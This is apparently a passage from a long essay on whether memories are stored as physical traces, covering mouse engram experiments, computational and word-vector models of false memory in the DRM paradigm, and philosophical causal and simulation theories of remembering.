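In her recent popular essay *Memory is not stored in the brain*, Trumbull argues that neuroscientists can only correlate brain activity with reports of remembering. Footprints also accompany walking, she points out, but that doesn't prove that walking is stored in footprints. Experiments on mice have gone beyond correlation. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) lists two further kinds of evidence: blocking a process to see whether the memory fails, and producing the process artificially to see whether the memory returns.

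In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) triggered recall artificially. They altered mice so that neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, would make a light-sensitive protein when they became active. A drug in the mice's food, doxycycline, prevented this. The researchers withdrew the drug for two days and gave the mice electric shocks in one chamber during that time, so the cells active in that period were labelled with the protein. They then restored the drug, moved the mice to a different chamber and shone blue light on the labelled cells through an optical fibre. Frightened mice freeze, so the researchers measured how much of the time the mice spent motionless.

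| Group | Mice | Freezing under the light |
|---|---|---|
| Shocked, light on one side of the brain | 12 | about 15% |
| Same, with one day of labelling instead of two | 5 | about 25% |
| Shocked, light on both sides | 6 | about 35% |
| Never shocked | 12 | no increase |
| Shocked, cells labelled but not light-sensitive | 12 | no increase |
| Cells labelled in a harmless place, shocked elsewhere | 5 | no increase |

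Mice that return to a chamber where they were shocked typically freeze about 60 per cent of the time, so the light was a weaker reminder than the real place. The last group, which matters most for the argument with Malcolm, had a fear memory and light-sensitive cells, but those cells were linked to a different place, and lighting them brought back no fear. If the shock caused the later freezing with nothing in between, it would be a mystery why one small set of cells could revive the fear and another could not.

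A year later, in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) at the same laboratory used the method to make mice fear a place where they had never been shocked. They labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber, A. The next day they shocked the mice in chamber B while using light to reactivate the cells from A. Back in A, the eight mice froze far more than they had before, and more than six control mice whose cells did not respond to light. The eight mice did not freeze more in a third chamber, C. In a repeat with 11 mice that had also visited C before the shock, the fear was again specific to A. Twelve mice without the light-sensitive protein did not acquire the fear of A, nor did nine that had the protein but received no light during the shock.

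The false memory seems to have competed with the true one. When the mice returned to B, they froze less than mice that had received the shock without the light. The procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. Two different chambers activated sets of cells that overlapped by about 30 per cent there, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may rely more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active. *A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex* reports a similar artificial memory created by stimulating cells outside the hippocampus.

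In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) replaced a smell with stimulation of one point in the smell system of mice, and a punishment or reward with stimulation of inputs to a brain area that signals them. The mice then behaved as if they had learned that the smell was bad or good, depending on which inputs were stimulated.

These experiments show that an experience leaves a lasting physical trace that is specific to it and helps cause later behaviour. They do not show that anyone can read the trace. The researchers knew which chamber the labelled cells belonged to only because they had put the mouse there. Nobody worked out the chamber's shape or smell from the cells, and the pulses of light contained no description of it. Freezing shows that a mouse is afraid, but very little about what it recalls. The false memory combined two real events,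 a visit to A and a shock, so the mice did not have to invent anything like the bread at the restaurant.

The light may not even reproduce the original activity. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) recorded from the hippocampus while they stimulated labelled cells. Unlabelled cells changed their firing too, and the network kept its usual relationships between pairs of cells rather than adopting the pattern the light imposed. An earlier review, *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles*, had called it unclear whether artificial reactivation involves the same memory content as natural recall. In this respect the light is more like a friend's question about a dinner than a command to open a file, because it starts a process that the mouse's brain completes.

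### When a disposition counts as storage

If a memory trace is only a disposition, perhaps it isn't storage, just as a fragile glass doesn't store its own shattering. But a glass need not owe its fragility to any particular event in its past. The labelled cells in the mice can revive a fear because of where the mice were when they received a shock, and a different history would have given that power to different cells.

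Hopfield's network, a connectionist model, is also a set of dispositions. Its connections make it tend to settle into certain patterns, but they contain no separate item for each memory. Hopfield nevertheless described those patterns as stored. By contrast, O'Loughlin (2014), in *Remembering without storing*, recommends connectionist networks, along with models of systems that change continuously, as ways to study memory without stored traces.

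Much of this disagreement is about what "storage" means. If it means keeping separate, unchanging items that could be read one at a time, then ACT-R stores memories, but Hopfield's network and the language model that Spens and Burgess trained on Jane's first day at work do not. If it means any lasting difference that depends on a particular event and that recall can use, then all three models store memories, and so do the mice. Critics who accept that experience changes synapses in this way have rejected storage only in the first sense.

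*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, describes two findings that are hard to explain without the lasting difference. In one experiment, stimulating cells in the dentate gyrus recovered fear memories that mice had formed in infancy and forgotten by adulthood. Something specific had survived, even though the adults could no longer show that they remembered. This is awkward for the view that memory is just an ability to act in certain ways, unless an ability can exist when no ordinary cue will bring it out. In the other experiment, new neurons gradually reorganised the wiring of the hippocampus, and precise memories turned into gist. Preventing the growth of new neurons kept the memories precise, and encouraging it made them general sooner. The physical details of a trace can therefore affect how precise a memory is, as well as whether it returns.

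### What the critics can predict

Epstein predicts that neuroscientists will never find a representation of a dollar bill in a brain, and that a complete snapshot of all 86 billion neurons would be meaningless outside the body that produced it. Gallistel's molecular store implies the opposite, since anyone who knew the code could read the numbers. But failing to find readable records would not count against a network account of memory. Nobody could find Jane's first day by inspecting a language model's connections, yet running the model with a suitable cue produces a version of it. A better test of Epstein's claim would be to copy the relevant wiring into a simulation, supply a cue and see whether the right memory came out.

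Hutto and Peeters treat brain, body and surroundings as equal partners, which suggests that an actor should remember less well away from the playhouse. Context models predict this too, because the setting is part of the cue. So evidence that surroundings help people remember favours neither side, unless it includes an effect that a change of cue can't explain.

Radical enactivists object more strongly to what models omit. *The is and oughts of remembering* points out that people reproach one another for forgetting, and argues that theories of storage and retrieval leave out the shared practices people need to tell the truth about the past. A witness in court and a guest telling a funny story may start from the same memory trace but owe their listeners different things. Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments on when people withhold an answer cover a small part of this. A model could include such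 decisions, but it would still not explain why a friend has a right to be hurt when someone forgets her wedding.

The critics predict very little about the errors themselves. They expect people to reconstruct the past and sometimes get it wrong, but their view doesn't imply that a list of words related to *sleep* will mislead people far more often than one related to *butterfly*. O'Loughlin's preferred models could supply such predictions, but they would also be definite procedures. A critic who used them would have to rely on Piccinini's distinction and say that the model computes the errors but the brain does not.

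## Whether the models err as people do, and for the same reasons

Unlike their critics, the computational accounts each have a model that makes roughly the same errors as people. These accounts can't all be right about how people recall, so a human-like error rate is weak evidence for any one of them.

### Five grades of success

A model can resemble people in ways that range from easy to very hard to achieve. The table gives an example of each from the DRM procedure.

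| What the model matches | Example |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | About nine in ten of the words it recalls are correct |
| Kinds of error | Its wrong words are mostly lures, and the lists that mislead it are the ones that mislead people |
| Changes in error | After a delay it loses studied words faster than lures |
| New results | It gives the right figures for an experiment nobody has run yet |
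| One person's recall | After a short test of one woman, it predicts which lures she will report |

A model may reproduce how often people recall the lure but be quite wrong about how much of their recall is correct, or the reverse. Koriat and colleagues brought together 108 DRM studies, in which people recalled the lure on 34 per cent of lists on average. Of all the words they recalled, 89 per cent were correct. The correlation between the two figures across the studies was −0.02. People also confuse the two measures. When 38 psychology students read a review of DRM research, 84 per cent concluded that a recalled word was about as likely to be a lure as a studied word. In the 108 studies, lures made up 6 per cent of the words recalled.

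Averages also hide large differences between lists. *Norms for word lists that create false memories* covers 36 lists, each designed to make people recall a particular word that isn't on it. At least 60 per cent of people falsely recalled *sleep* and *window*, but only 10 per cent falsely recalled *king*. A model that produced all these missing words at the same rate could match the average without explaining why people falsely recall *sleep* much more often than *king*.

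### False memories from word vectors

The most striking recent match comes from a system that nobody designed as a model of memory. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used BGE-large, an encoder that turns a piece of text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|),

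where |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Barman and colleagues encoded 24 published DRM lists and their lures. Their system accepted a test word as old if its similarity reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, it accepted 14 of the 24 lures, a rate of 0.583, and no unrelated words. They put the human rate at about 0.55 and say they got this close with "zero parameter tuning".

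*The Price of Meaning* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested other kinds of memory. One was a network of linked items that used a smaller encoder, MiniLM. Another was the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which was given the list in its prompt and asked whether the lure was on it. The paper also tested a keyword search, which matches words and ignores their meaning.

| System | Threshold | Lures accepted |
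|---|---|---|
| BGE-large, first paper | 0.82 | 14 of 24 |
| BGE-large, follow-up | 0.864 | 14 of 24 |
| MiniLM | 0.82 | 5 of 24 |
| Language model with the list in its prompt | none | 0 |
| Keyword search | not given | 0 |

### A prediction or a calibration?

The first two rows of the table show different thresholds, even though the encoder, lists, lure rate and rule for setting the threshold (the system must accept no unrelated words) are the same. The first paper may have measured similarity differently from the follow-up, which compares each test word with the average of the list's vectors. But the follow-up describes the two results as matching exactly and does not mention the change. It also reports trying thresholds from 0.50 upwards in steps of 0.01, which could not have produced 0.864. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the second result adds little support to the first.

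Barman and colleagues set the threshold using unrelated words, rather than to match the human lure rate, and then counted the lures. The result is therefore a prediction of sorts, but it depends on choices they could have made differently. The lowest threshold that meets their rule is determined by the unrelated word most similar to a list. Testing more unrelated words might raise that threshold, and so lower the lure rate, but could not do the reverse. The choice of encoder matters even more. If they had started with MiniLM, they would have reported a lure rate of 0.208 and no match with people.

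In any case, the close match between the vector system's rate of 0.583 and the human rate of 0.55 means little. With 24 lists, one lure changes the system's rate by about four percentage points, more than the gap between the two. The human rate is also the wrong comparison, because it measures recall and the system's task is recognition. In a recognition test, Roediger and McDermott's participants accepted 84 per cent of the lures, well above the system's rate.

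The first paper also reports a human-like forgetting curve, in which the chance of retrieval falls in proportion to t^(−b), where t is time. In people, *b* is about 0.5, so retention halves when the delay quadruples. The system's *b* was 0.46 with 10,000 competing sentences in memory and 0.009 with none. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.46 comes from a tuned range of settings. In the follow-up they adjusted the rate of decay to reproduce it, so the similar value there (0.44) is not independent confirmation. The contrast between 0.46 and 0.009 is better evidence, because the decay function was the same in both cases. It suggests that in a system of this kind, retrieval fails far more because of competition between memories than because of the passage of time.

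### Several routes to the same wrong word

*The Price of Meaning* includes a proof of why similarity search is prone to accept lures. Suppose *bed*, *tired* and *dream* score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 for similarity to their list, and the vector for *sleep* is a mixture of theirs in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Its score is then the same mixture of their scores:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.86 ≈ 0.89.

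Any threshold low enough to accept all three studied words also accepts *sleep*. Real lures are only roughly mixtures of the words on their lists, so the proof allows a margin of error. The proof also implies that whenever the system rejected a lure, it must have rejected some of the studied words or accepted them only narrowly.

People may be misled in this way, but fSAM produces the same word through associations, and semantic compression produces it through a stored topic. If Underwood was right, the person thought of *sleep* while studying the list and so has a trace of it, which the vector system never has.

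*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that larger language models hardly ever accept lures, whereas people accept about 70 per cent of them on the same lists. Smaller models made more mistakes. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model accepted 11.4 per cent of lures and 5.3 per cent of other unstudied words. The paper describes this result as consistent with the human effect, although it differs in size.

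Barman and colleagues attribute the difference to a language model's ability to check the exact words in its prompt. People have no such record, so when they try to work out where a memory came from, they have to rely on the same representations that made the lure seem familiar. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it on people.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Experiments that change the conditions of study or testing, for example by warning people about lures, are more informative than a single error rate. A system with a single threshold can respond to a warning only by becoming stricter, and because the lure scores in the same range as the studied words, it will reject some of those too. A person with a separate way of checking could reject the lure and keep the rest. In the studies that Koriat and colleagues review, warnings hardly reduced false memories of lures,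 which fits a single threshold. But people may have a separate check that doesn't help here, since someone who clearly remembers *bed* and *tired* still can't rule out that *sleep* was on the list too.

Among the DRM studies with below-average correct recall, those in which people recalled more studied words also had more false recall (a correlation of 0.55). Among the studies with better recall, those in which people recalled more studied words had less false recall (−0.43). The first pattern is what we would expect if the lure were simply a blend of the studied words, since strengthening their traces should strengthen the lure. The second suggests that good memory for the words also helps people reject the lure, so a model needs both processes. Koriat and colleagues are cautious about this because the studies differed in many other ways. An experiment that varied only the study time would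 be more convincing.

The list-strength effect can't distinguish language models from people. REM correctly predicts that repeating some words on a list does not make people worse at recognising the others. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in a language model, even though the rate at which the model falsely recognises words that weren't on the list is very different from a person's.

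A delay should affect the mechanisms differently. Word vectors stay the same over time, so the vector system can't predict anything about old lists without a further assumption. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that lures will outlast studied words because gist fades slowly. Koriat and colleagues add that once the gist has gone too, people should recall fewer lures but more unrelated wrong words, because they can no longer tell that those words are out of place. In the studies with poorer recall, participants produced more of these other errors, an average of 3.3 each compared with 2.1.

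Jou and Flores (2013), in *How are false memories distinguishable from true memories in the Deese–Roediger–McDermott paradigm?*, found that people were slightly but reliably less confident in lures than in studied words, although psychologists often cite Roediger and McDermott's experiments as evidence that people are equally confident in both. The difference is a problem for any model in which lures and studied words are indistinguishable.

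Identifying the source of a word requires more than its meaning. Suppose two people take turns reading the list aloud, and a participant has to say which of them said *sleep*. A vector that represents only meaning contains no information about voices, so the system cannot identify a speaker. A person who had thought of the word during the list might attribute that thought to one of the speakers. People can also use missing details as evidence. *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* discusses the distinctiveness heuristic, in which a person rejects a word because she would expect to remember more about it if she had encountered it. This may be why showing a picture with each word reduces false recognition.

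### How to recognise the right theory

Several models could pass a few such tests. Popov (2023), in *If God Handed Us the Ground-Truth Theory of Memory*, asks what would convince psychologists that they had found the right one. He takes Newton's law of gravitation as his standard. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used it to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Popov argues that memory modellers rarely make such risky predictions. They adjust a model's settings to fit each new experiment, then cite all the earlier fits as support. He compares this to giving the Earth one mass when calculating its orbit around the Sun and another when calculating the Moon's orbit around the Earth.

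His Principle of Completeness is that the right theory would predict exactly how an individual will perform on any new memory task. Its only adjustable settings would be those that differ between people, and a standard set of tests would fix them beforehand. A student with a vocabulary exam could take these tests and then use the theory to work out how often and when to study each word. If she followed that schedule and failed, the result would count against the theory.

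Researchers could follow the same plan in a DRM experiment, estimating how strict each person is from their answers to unrelated words and then predicting which lures that person will accept. Barman and colleagues worked in this order, but their system doesn't represent anyone in particular. It always or never accepts *sleep*, whereas some people accept it and others don't.

Popov gives one example of the kind of test he wants. In 2022 Klaus Oberauer and colleagues used a model of serial recall called SOB-CS to predict the results of a new task, keeping the settings they had always used. The predicted effects were the wrong size. The researchers could have changed the settings to improve the fit, but they instead reported that the model had failed.

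*False memories from nowhere* reports a more successful prediction, using DRM lists made of invented words. A language-based model calculated how similar the words were in meaning, and people were more likely to falsely recognise a new invented word if the model rated it as similar to those on the list. No one could have learned associations between these words beforehand. However, the model built its vectors from fragments of spelling, so a strict test would have to separate similarity in meaning from similarity in spelling.

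A complete theory would also have to cover very different kinds of error. *Multimodal prior knowledge determines false memory formation* notes that people who make many DRM errors are not consistently more prone to accept misleading information about an event. This may be partly because misinformation experiments use few items and so measure individuals poorly. If the weak relationship is real, a model will not be able to predict from a person's DRM score how easily a leading question will mislead her. Popov wants researchers to give the same people a wide range of memory tasks, which would help to show whether the relationship is really weak. The best existing collections cover only episodic memory and leave out important variables such as the delay before the test.

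The obvious objection to Popov's principle is that people are too complicated. The woman who remembered bread drew on every restaurant she had ever visited, and no short test could recover all of that. Popov is hopeful that researchers can measure more of what people know, and mentions work that estimates how familiar words are to someone from text that person has produced. His principle is still more useful for comparing models than for deciding when the work is finished. It is mainly a standard for predictions, so two theories with different mechanisms could in principle both meet it. Popov accepts this, and says that a good theory must also describe the mechanism. But a model with the wrong mechanism is much less likely to predict the results of a series of new tasks than to match a single experiment it was adjusted to fit.

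### Passages and stories

Word lists leave out most of what people use their knowledge for when they read. Andrews, in *A Bayesian Model of Memory for Text*, tested a model on ordinary prose. It first learned topics from 184,271 passages of British English. A topic is a set of probabilities for words, so one topic favours *theatre*, *stage* and *opera*, and another favours *pub*, *beer* and *drinking*. When the model reads a new passage, it uses Bayes' rule to infer the mixture of topics. The probability that it will "remember" a word *w* is then

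P(w) = π₁φ₁(w) + π₂φ₂(w) + …,

where each π is a topic's share of the passage and φ(w) is the probability of the word within that topic. After a passage that recommended exercise as a remedy for stress, the model's most probable words included *gym*, *yoga* and *swimming*, none of which the passage had mentioned.

Andrews had 216 people each read three of 50 passages, play Tetris for a minute after each one, and then take a recognition or recall test. The new words in the recognition test came from neighbouring paragraphs, so they fitted the passage's subject. People wrongly accepted 27 per cent of these new words and missed 22 per cent of the words they had read. In the recall test, 30 per cent of the words they typed had not been in the passage.

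The topic model predicted people's answers better than two rivals that averaged the associations between a test word and the words in the passage. The statistical evidence for this is overwhelming, as Andrews says, but the advantage for any one word was modest. If about half the tests were recall tests and people typed around seven words in each, the topic model gave a recalled word roughly one and a half times the probability the better rival gave it.

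This was still a demanding test, because the model predicted recall of particular words and Andrews did not adjust those predictions to fit the readers' answers. But the model stores only topics. It keeps neither word order nor a record of which words appeared in the passage, and Andrews supplied that information separately when analysing the recognition test. The results therefore show that the subject of a passage influences what people remember, but they do not show how people tell the words they read from others that would have fitted just as well. Simulations that produce whole stories, such as Spens and Burgess's version of Bartlett's experiment, have yet to make such specific predictions about readers.

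Testing models of stories also requires an estimate of how much readers retained. Georgiou and colleagues obtained one from a recognition test that mixed a story's clauses with plausible invented ones. If a reader retained M of N clauses and guessed about the rest, the share of real clauses she accepts should be

P(hit) = M/N + (1 − M/N) × P(false alarm).

With 40 clauses, a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, M is 30. Unlike the estimate Zhong and colleagues used to test their tree model, this one does not depend on the reader's retelling. But it treats every false alarm as a guess, even when a reader accepts an invented clause because her schema supplied the same detail. A model of reconstruction should distinguish such errors from guesses.

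### Deciding what to say

Many of these models report whatever retrieval produces, but people often keep a doubtful answer to themselves. Koriat and Goldsmith proposed that a person first judges how likely an answer is to be right, then gives it only if that probability is high enough. If a correct answer earns *g* and a wrong one costs *l*, answering pays when the probability is greater than

l / (g + l).

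A detail is worth reporting if its probability of being correct is above 0.5 when the reward for a correct answer equals the penalty for a mistake, or above 0.8 when the penalty is four times the reward. Suppose a witness can think of five details, with probabilities of being correct of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. If she has to report them all, she can expect 74 per cent to be correct. If she reports only the three above 0.8, she can expect 90 per cent to be correct, though her memory is no better. In one experiment with a strong incentive to be accurate, a quarter of the participants reported nothing that was wrong. People still report DRM lures under this rule because they feel sure of them.

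People can also avoid mistakes by being vague. A witness who isn't sure that something happened at four o'clock can say "late in the afternoon". In experiments, Goldsmith and colleagues found that people give less precise answers when they are less confident in the precise one. DRM tests don't allow this, since a participant cannot write "something to do with bedtime". Koriat and colleagues point out that gist causes errors in these experiments, while people use it in everyday life to avoid them.

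The Bayesian model of object size already contains the information needed to choose a level of detail for an answer. The woman who remembered an apple's size as 0.25 combined a trace and a prior whose precisions add up to 800, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.035. She could say the size was between 0.18 and 0.32 and expect to be right 95 per cent of the time. Hemmer and Steyvers asked people for a single size, so their experiment could not show whether people would choose such a range.

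The listener is harder to include in a model. Koriat and Goldsmith quote Neisser's view that a theory of memory "will have to deal with persons, motives, and social situations". Hintzman, who created MINERVA 2, later complained in *Research Strategy in the Study of Memory* that the field is more concerned with which words were on a list than with the many things people use memory for. The woman will probably mention the overcooked fish if her friend is considering the restaurant, but she may start with the broken glass if he wants to be entertained. He could ask the same question in both cases, and her trace of the evening would be the same. To predict her answer, a model would have to represent what she thinks he wants to know. Experiments that give everyone the same instruction to write down a list of words provide no data on that.

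## When a reconstruction counts as remembering

Suppose the woman tells her brother about her dinner, and he later repeats her account word for word. The two reports are identical, but only she remembers the dinner. A model that predicted everything she would say might therefore capture her memory, or only her reports. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes remembering an event from repeating an account of it, particularly about whether a memory needs a causal link to the event.

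### A painter and an accident

In 1966, Martin and Deutscher imagined a painter who sets out to paint an invented scene but unknowingly paints one he saw as a child. As Langland-Hassan recounts in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, they held that the painter is remembering because the picture came from his past experience, even though he believes he invented it.

The causal theory of memory starts from three conditions. The person must represent the event fairly accurately, must have observed it, and must be in a state that the experience helped produce and that now helps produce the representation. Michaelian and Robins (2018) illustrate the third condition in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* with a man called Roger, who goes to a magic show and later has an accident that erases all memory of his past and leaves him prone to making up stories about his life. One of these stories happens to match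 the show in every detail. Roger meets the first two conditions, but his story is accurate only by luck.

An experience can cause a later belief about it without the person remembering it. In one of Martin and Deutscher's examples, Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident erases Kent's memory of the first, so Gray tells him the story. Kent eventually forgets this conversation and believes he remembers the first accident. His experience caused his belief, but only through Gray, so Kent has just relearned what happened. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the experience to leave a state in the person that helps produce the later recall.

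A person can be reminded of an event and still count as remembering it. Robins (2016) notes in *Representing the past* that Martin and Deutscher accepted a case as remembering even if the prompt contained every detail the person could give, as long as the inner state also contributed. The content of a report can't show whether the inner state contributed. When MINERVA 2 received a complete dinner as its cue, it returned that dinner unchanged whether or not the woman had ever had it.

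A case involving hypnosis suggests that one more condition is needed. Suppose a hypnotist at a party makes a guest so suggestible that she later believes whatever a friend tells her about the evening. The party has left a lasting state in her, and that state helps her give an accurate account if the friend tells the truth, but the state is only suggestibility and not a memory of the party. Martin and Deutscher ruled out such cases by requiring the state to share the structure of the event, as the grooves of a record share the structure of the music. Robins thinks this requirement is too strict and that the state only needs to represent the event.

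### When several events share a trace

The causal theory assumes that each recollection can be traced back to one event. Langland-Hassan calls a trace *monogamous* if one event produced it and it serves to recall only that event. A *promiscuous* trace comes from several events and can serve to recall any of them. Michaelian and Robins explain that if several experiences shape one trace, or several traces contribute to one recollection, the recollection has causal links to several events. Those links then don't determine which event the person is remembering.

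Robins raises this point against philosophers who combine the causal theory with network models of memory. She gives the example of a network that links parties with things found at them. The link to balloons is strong in childhood and weakens as later parties have wine instead. She argues that because every party adjusts the same links, no party leaves a lasting mark of its own, so a memory can't be traced to a particular party in the way the causal theory requires.

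This conclusion seems too strong, at least for Hopfield's network when it holds few memories. The network stored the woman's three dinners in one set of connections, none of which belongs to a single dinner. With all three stored, the first dinner has an energy of −32 and is a low point, so the network can settle there. If the network had stored only the other two, the first dinner's energy would be 0, and changing any one feature would lower it to −4, so the network would not settle there. Its recall of the first dinner therefore depends on that dinner having happened, even though the dinner has no separate trace.

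Martin and Deutscher wanted more than this dependence, because Kent's belief also depends on his accident. But Gray passes the information back to Kent from outside, and nobody does this for the network. The dependence can also fade as a network learns more. After Spens and Burgess's language model had learned many other stories, its account of Jane's first day at work described her saving up for a house.

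### Remembering as reliable imagining

In 2011, Kourken Michaelian responded to the problem of construction by loosening the causal theory to let a memory contain new content, provided that some of its content came from the event. He later dropped the causal requirement. *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, by Andonovski and Michaelian, sets out the resulting simulation theory. On this theory, a person remembers an event if she has a representation of it produced by a properly functioning "episodic construction system" that aims to represent an event from her own past. The system functions properly if it tends to be accurate in normal conditions. "Aims" means only that the system is responding to cues for such an event.

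The system often uses a trace of the event, but it can also work entirely from other material, such as memories of similar occasions. Michaelian has come to accept that relearning can be remembering, so Kent may remember his accident after all. In 2022 he also dropped the requirement that the event belong to the person's own past. Without it, someone could in principle remember what her grandparents went through in the Second World War.

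Andonovski and Michaelian's main evidence is that remembering and imagining engage many of the same brain networks, and that people with amnesia often have trouble imagining new events. They acknowledge preliminary evidence that remembering the past differs from imagining the future. Munro (2020) argues in *Remembering the Past and Imagining the Actual* that remembering is a different kind of process from imagining future or merely possible events, because the two differ in what they contribute to knowledge.

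Michaelian also argues that the same process may be at work whether most, a little or none of a memory's content comes from the event. If so, nothing in the process marks the point at which remembering stops. In the Bayesian model of object size, for example, the woman's answer was a weighted average of the apple size she expected and the size in her trace, with a weight, *w*, of 0.25 on the expected size. As the trace loses samples, *w* rises. When no samples are left, the formula is still the same, but *w* is 1 and she gives the average size of apples, 0.4. If the apple was 0.4, and her guesses are usually accurate enough, a simulationist can say that she remembers its size.

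A causal theorist can reply that 1 − *w* also measures how much her answer depends on the apple's size. If the apple had been 0.1 larger, her answer would have been 0.075 larger on average with *w* at 0.25, but no larger with *w* at 1. When *w* is 1, her answer contains no information about that apple beyond what is true of apples in general.

A reconstruction can be reliable without containing any information retained from the original experience. Steyvers and Hemmer's participants could often guess what was in photographs they had never seen. They weren't trying to recall anything, but someone who had seen a photograph, forgotten it completely and made the same guesses while trying to recall it would seem to meet Michaelian's conditions.

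Andonovski and Michaelian expect most people to find such verdicts strange, but they argue that intuitions should give way to evidence about how the system works. They count it as progress when evidence removes a familiar distinction, such as the one between remembering and relearning. This is a reasonable position about mechanisms, but a theory of recall also has to explain how people can report things they could not have guessed.

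### What memory might be for

Before he defended a lasting causal link against Malcolm, De Brigard questioned whether the purpose of memory is to record the past. In *Reconstructing Memory* (2011), he proposed that remembering is one operation of a larger system that produces thoughts about what could have happened, and that these thoughts help people anticipate what may happen next.

De Brigard imagines a driver who sees a red Datsun go through a yield sign and hit a truck. The driver is busy watching the road and reaching for the brake, so he takes in almost nothing about the sign. Half an hour later, a policeman asks about the stop sign, and the driver recalls seeing one. He has encountered more stop signs than yield signs, so this was a sensible way to fill the gap. In De Brigard's view, the memory is false, but the system that produced it is working well.

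He argues that false memories are too common and too regular to be malfunctions. He admits that something can malfunction often. Meerkats' alarm calls, for example, are still meant to warn of predators, even though more of them are false alarms now that predators are scarcer. But he sees no similar change in human surroundings that would have made memory less reliable. He also cites studies in which patients with amnesia falsely recognised fewer DRM lures than healthy people did, so these errors are unlikely to be a sign of damaged memory.

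The claim that people misremember often is doubtful for ordinary events, given how accurately people recalled the hospital tour. The plausibility of the errors is better evidence for De Brigard's view. But a system built to save storage would also make plausible errors, as the compression models do. De Brigard objects that people make such errors even with short word lists, when there is little to store. His objection assumes that people compress less when they have less to learn, but someone who usually stores the topic of what she hears may do the same in a laboratory.

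The published version of the argument, *Is memory for remembering?* (2014), claims only that many ordinary cases of misremembering are the normal result of this larger system. That leaves the causal question open, because the output of a system designed for imagining might still count as remembering only if the event shaped it. In *Is De Brigard a simulationist?*, Michaelian, Álvarez and Openshaw (2025) conclude that De Brigard has yet to say whether remembering requires a causal link of the right kind.

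### Mistakes that depend on retention

Robins thinks memory errors are a problem for constructive theories as well as for the idea that memory is a faithful archive. In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2016), she describes a constructive view on which memory keeps generalised information but nothing from particular events. This view explains why people make mistakes, but it has trouble explaining why they make those specific mistakes.

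A student who wrongly recalls *sleep* after a DRM list would probably not have written it if she had retained nothing from the list. Robins calls this misremembering and distinguishes it from confabulation, in which the person's account has no such basis in the event. The amnesia studies that De Brigard cites also support Robins, because people who retain less of a list are less likely to accept its lure.

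General knowledge alone can't explain the student's error. She knew the same things about sleep and windows before hearing either list. If she recalls *sleep* after one list and *window* after the other, she must have retained something from each list. Robins therefore favours a theory in which people keep information about particular events and use it to construct what they recall.

A simulationist can reply that the reliability requirement separates the two errors, since confabulation comes from a generally unreliable system, whereas misremembering is an occasional error by a reliable one. The simulation theory also allows for traces. Michaelian and colleagues point out that Michaelian uses them to explain forgetting, among other things, and denies only that every case of remembering requires a trace from the event. He can therefore explain the error with *sleep* in much the same way as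 Robins does.

This reply makes the simulation theory compatible with the DRM results, but it relies on the trace to explain them, and the trace is optional under the theory. The trace needn't contain much, however, since the semantic compression model produces lures from little more than a stored topic. The DRM results support Robins's claim that something from the particular list survives, but they don't show that people keep separate records of its words.

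Robins raises a further difficulty in *Confabulation and constructive memory*. Psychiatrists treat confabulation as a symptom. If errors are part of what memory is supposed to produce, a constructive theory has to explain why this error is a sign of malfunction. The simulationist can answer that confabulation comes from an unreliable process, but that answer requires an independent standard for how often a healthy memory may be mistaken.

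### A causal link without a private trace

Langland-Hassan tries to keep the causal requirement while accepting that traces are promiscuous. He starts with two dishes he has cooked. He made saag paneer only once, six months ago, and remembers doing it. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months and can't remember the first time, although it was more recent than the saag paneer and he can picture it just as accurately. He calls this forgetting through repetition.

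The oatmeal case is awkward for the simulation theory. If picturing an event accurately and reliably were enough to remember it, he would remember the first oatmeal after all. Someone whose exercise log showed a run 459 days ago could likewise remember tying her shoes that day by picturing how she always ties them. A simulationist can accept this, but would then also have to accept that people hardly ever forget a routine event.

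Langland-Hassan thinks monogamous traces, which each store one event, do no better, because a brain would gain nothing by storing a dozen traces that it couldn't tell apart. MINERVA 2 shows a possible gain, because a general cue such as "making oatmeal" would return a blend of all the traces, which would become more typical as their number grew. To recover the first morning, the model would need a cue that fits that morning better than the rest. A system with one trace per event can therefore get better at picturing how oatmeal is usually made while getting worse at recalling any one occasion.

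In his own proposal, traces are like stage props that a theatre company uses in many plays, so something other than the traces can tie a reconstruction to one event. This could be his belief that he has made saag paneer only once. Cooking the dish produced this belief, which lets him take his picture of the kitchen and the spinach as a memory of that occasion. If he made the dish every week, he would lose the belief, and with it his memory of the first time.

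The other possibility is fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something it has met recently. A man locks his door, walks to the lift and wonders whether he locked it. He can picture himself locking it because he has done so many times. But the picture comes to mind more easily than usual because he did it a minute ago, and this ease makes it feel like a memory. Fluency can also mislead. In experiments by Whittlesea, people were more likely to say that a word had been on a list if it was easier to read, unless they knew that the researchers were varying its clarity.

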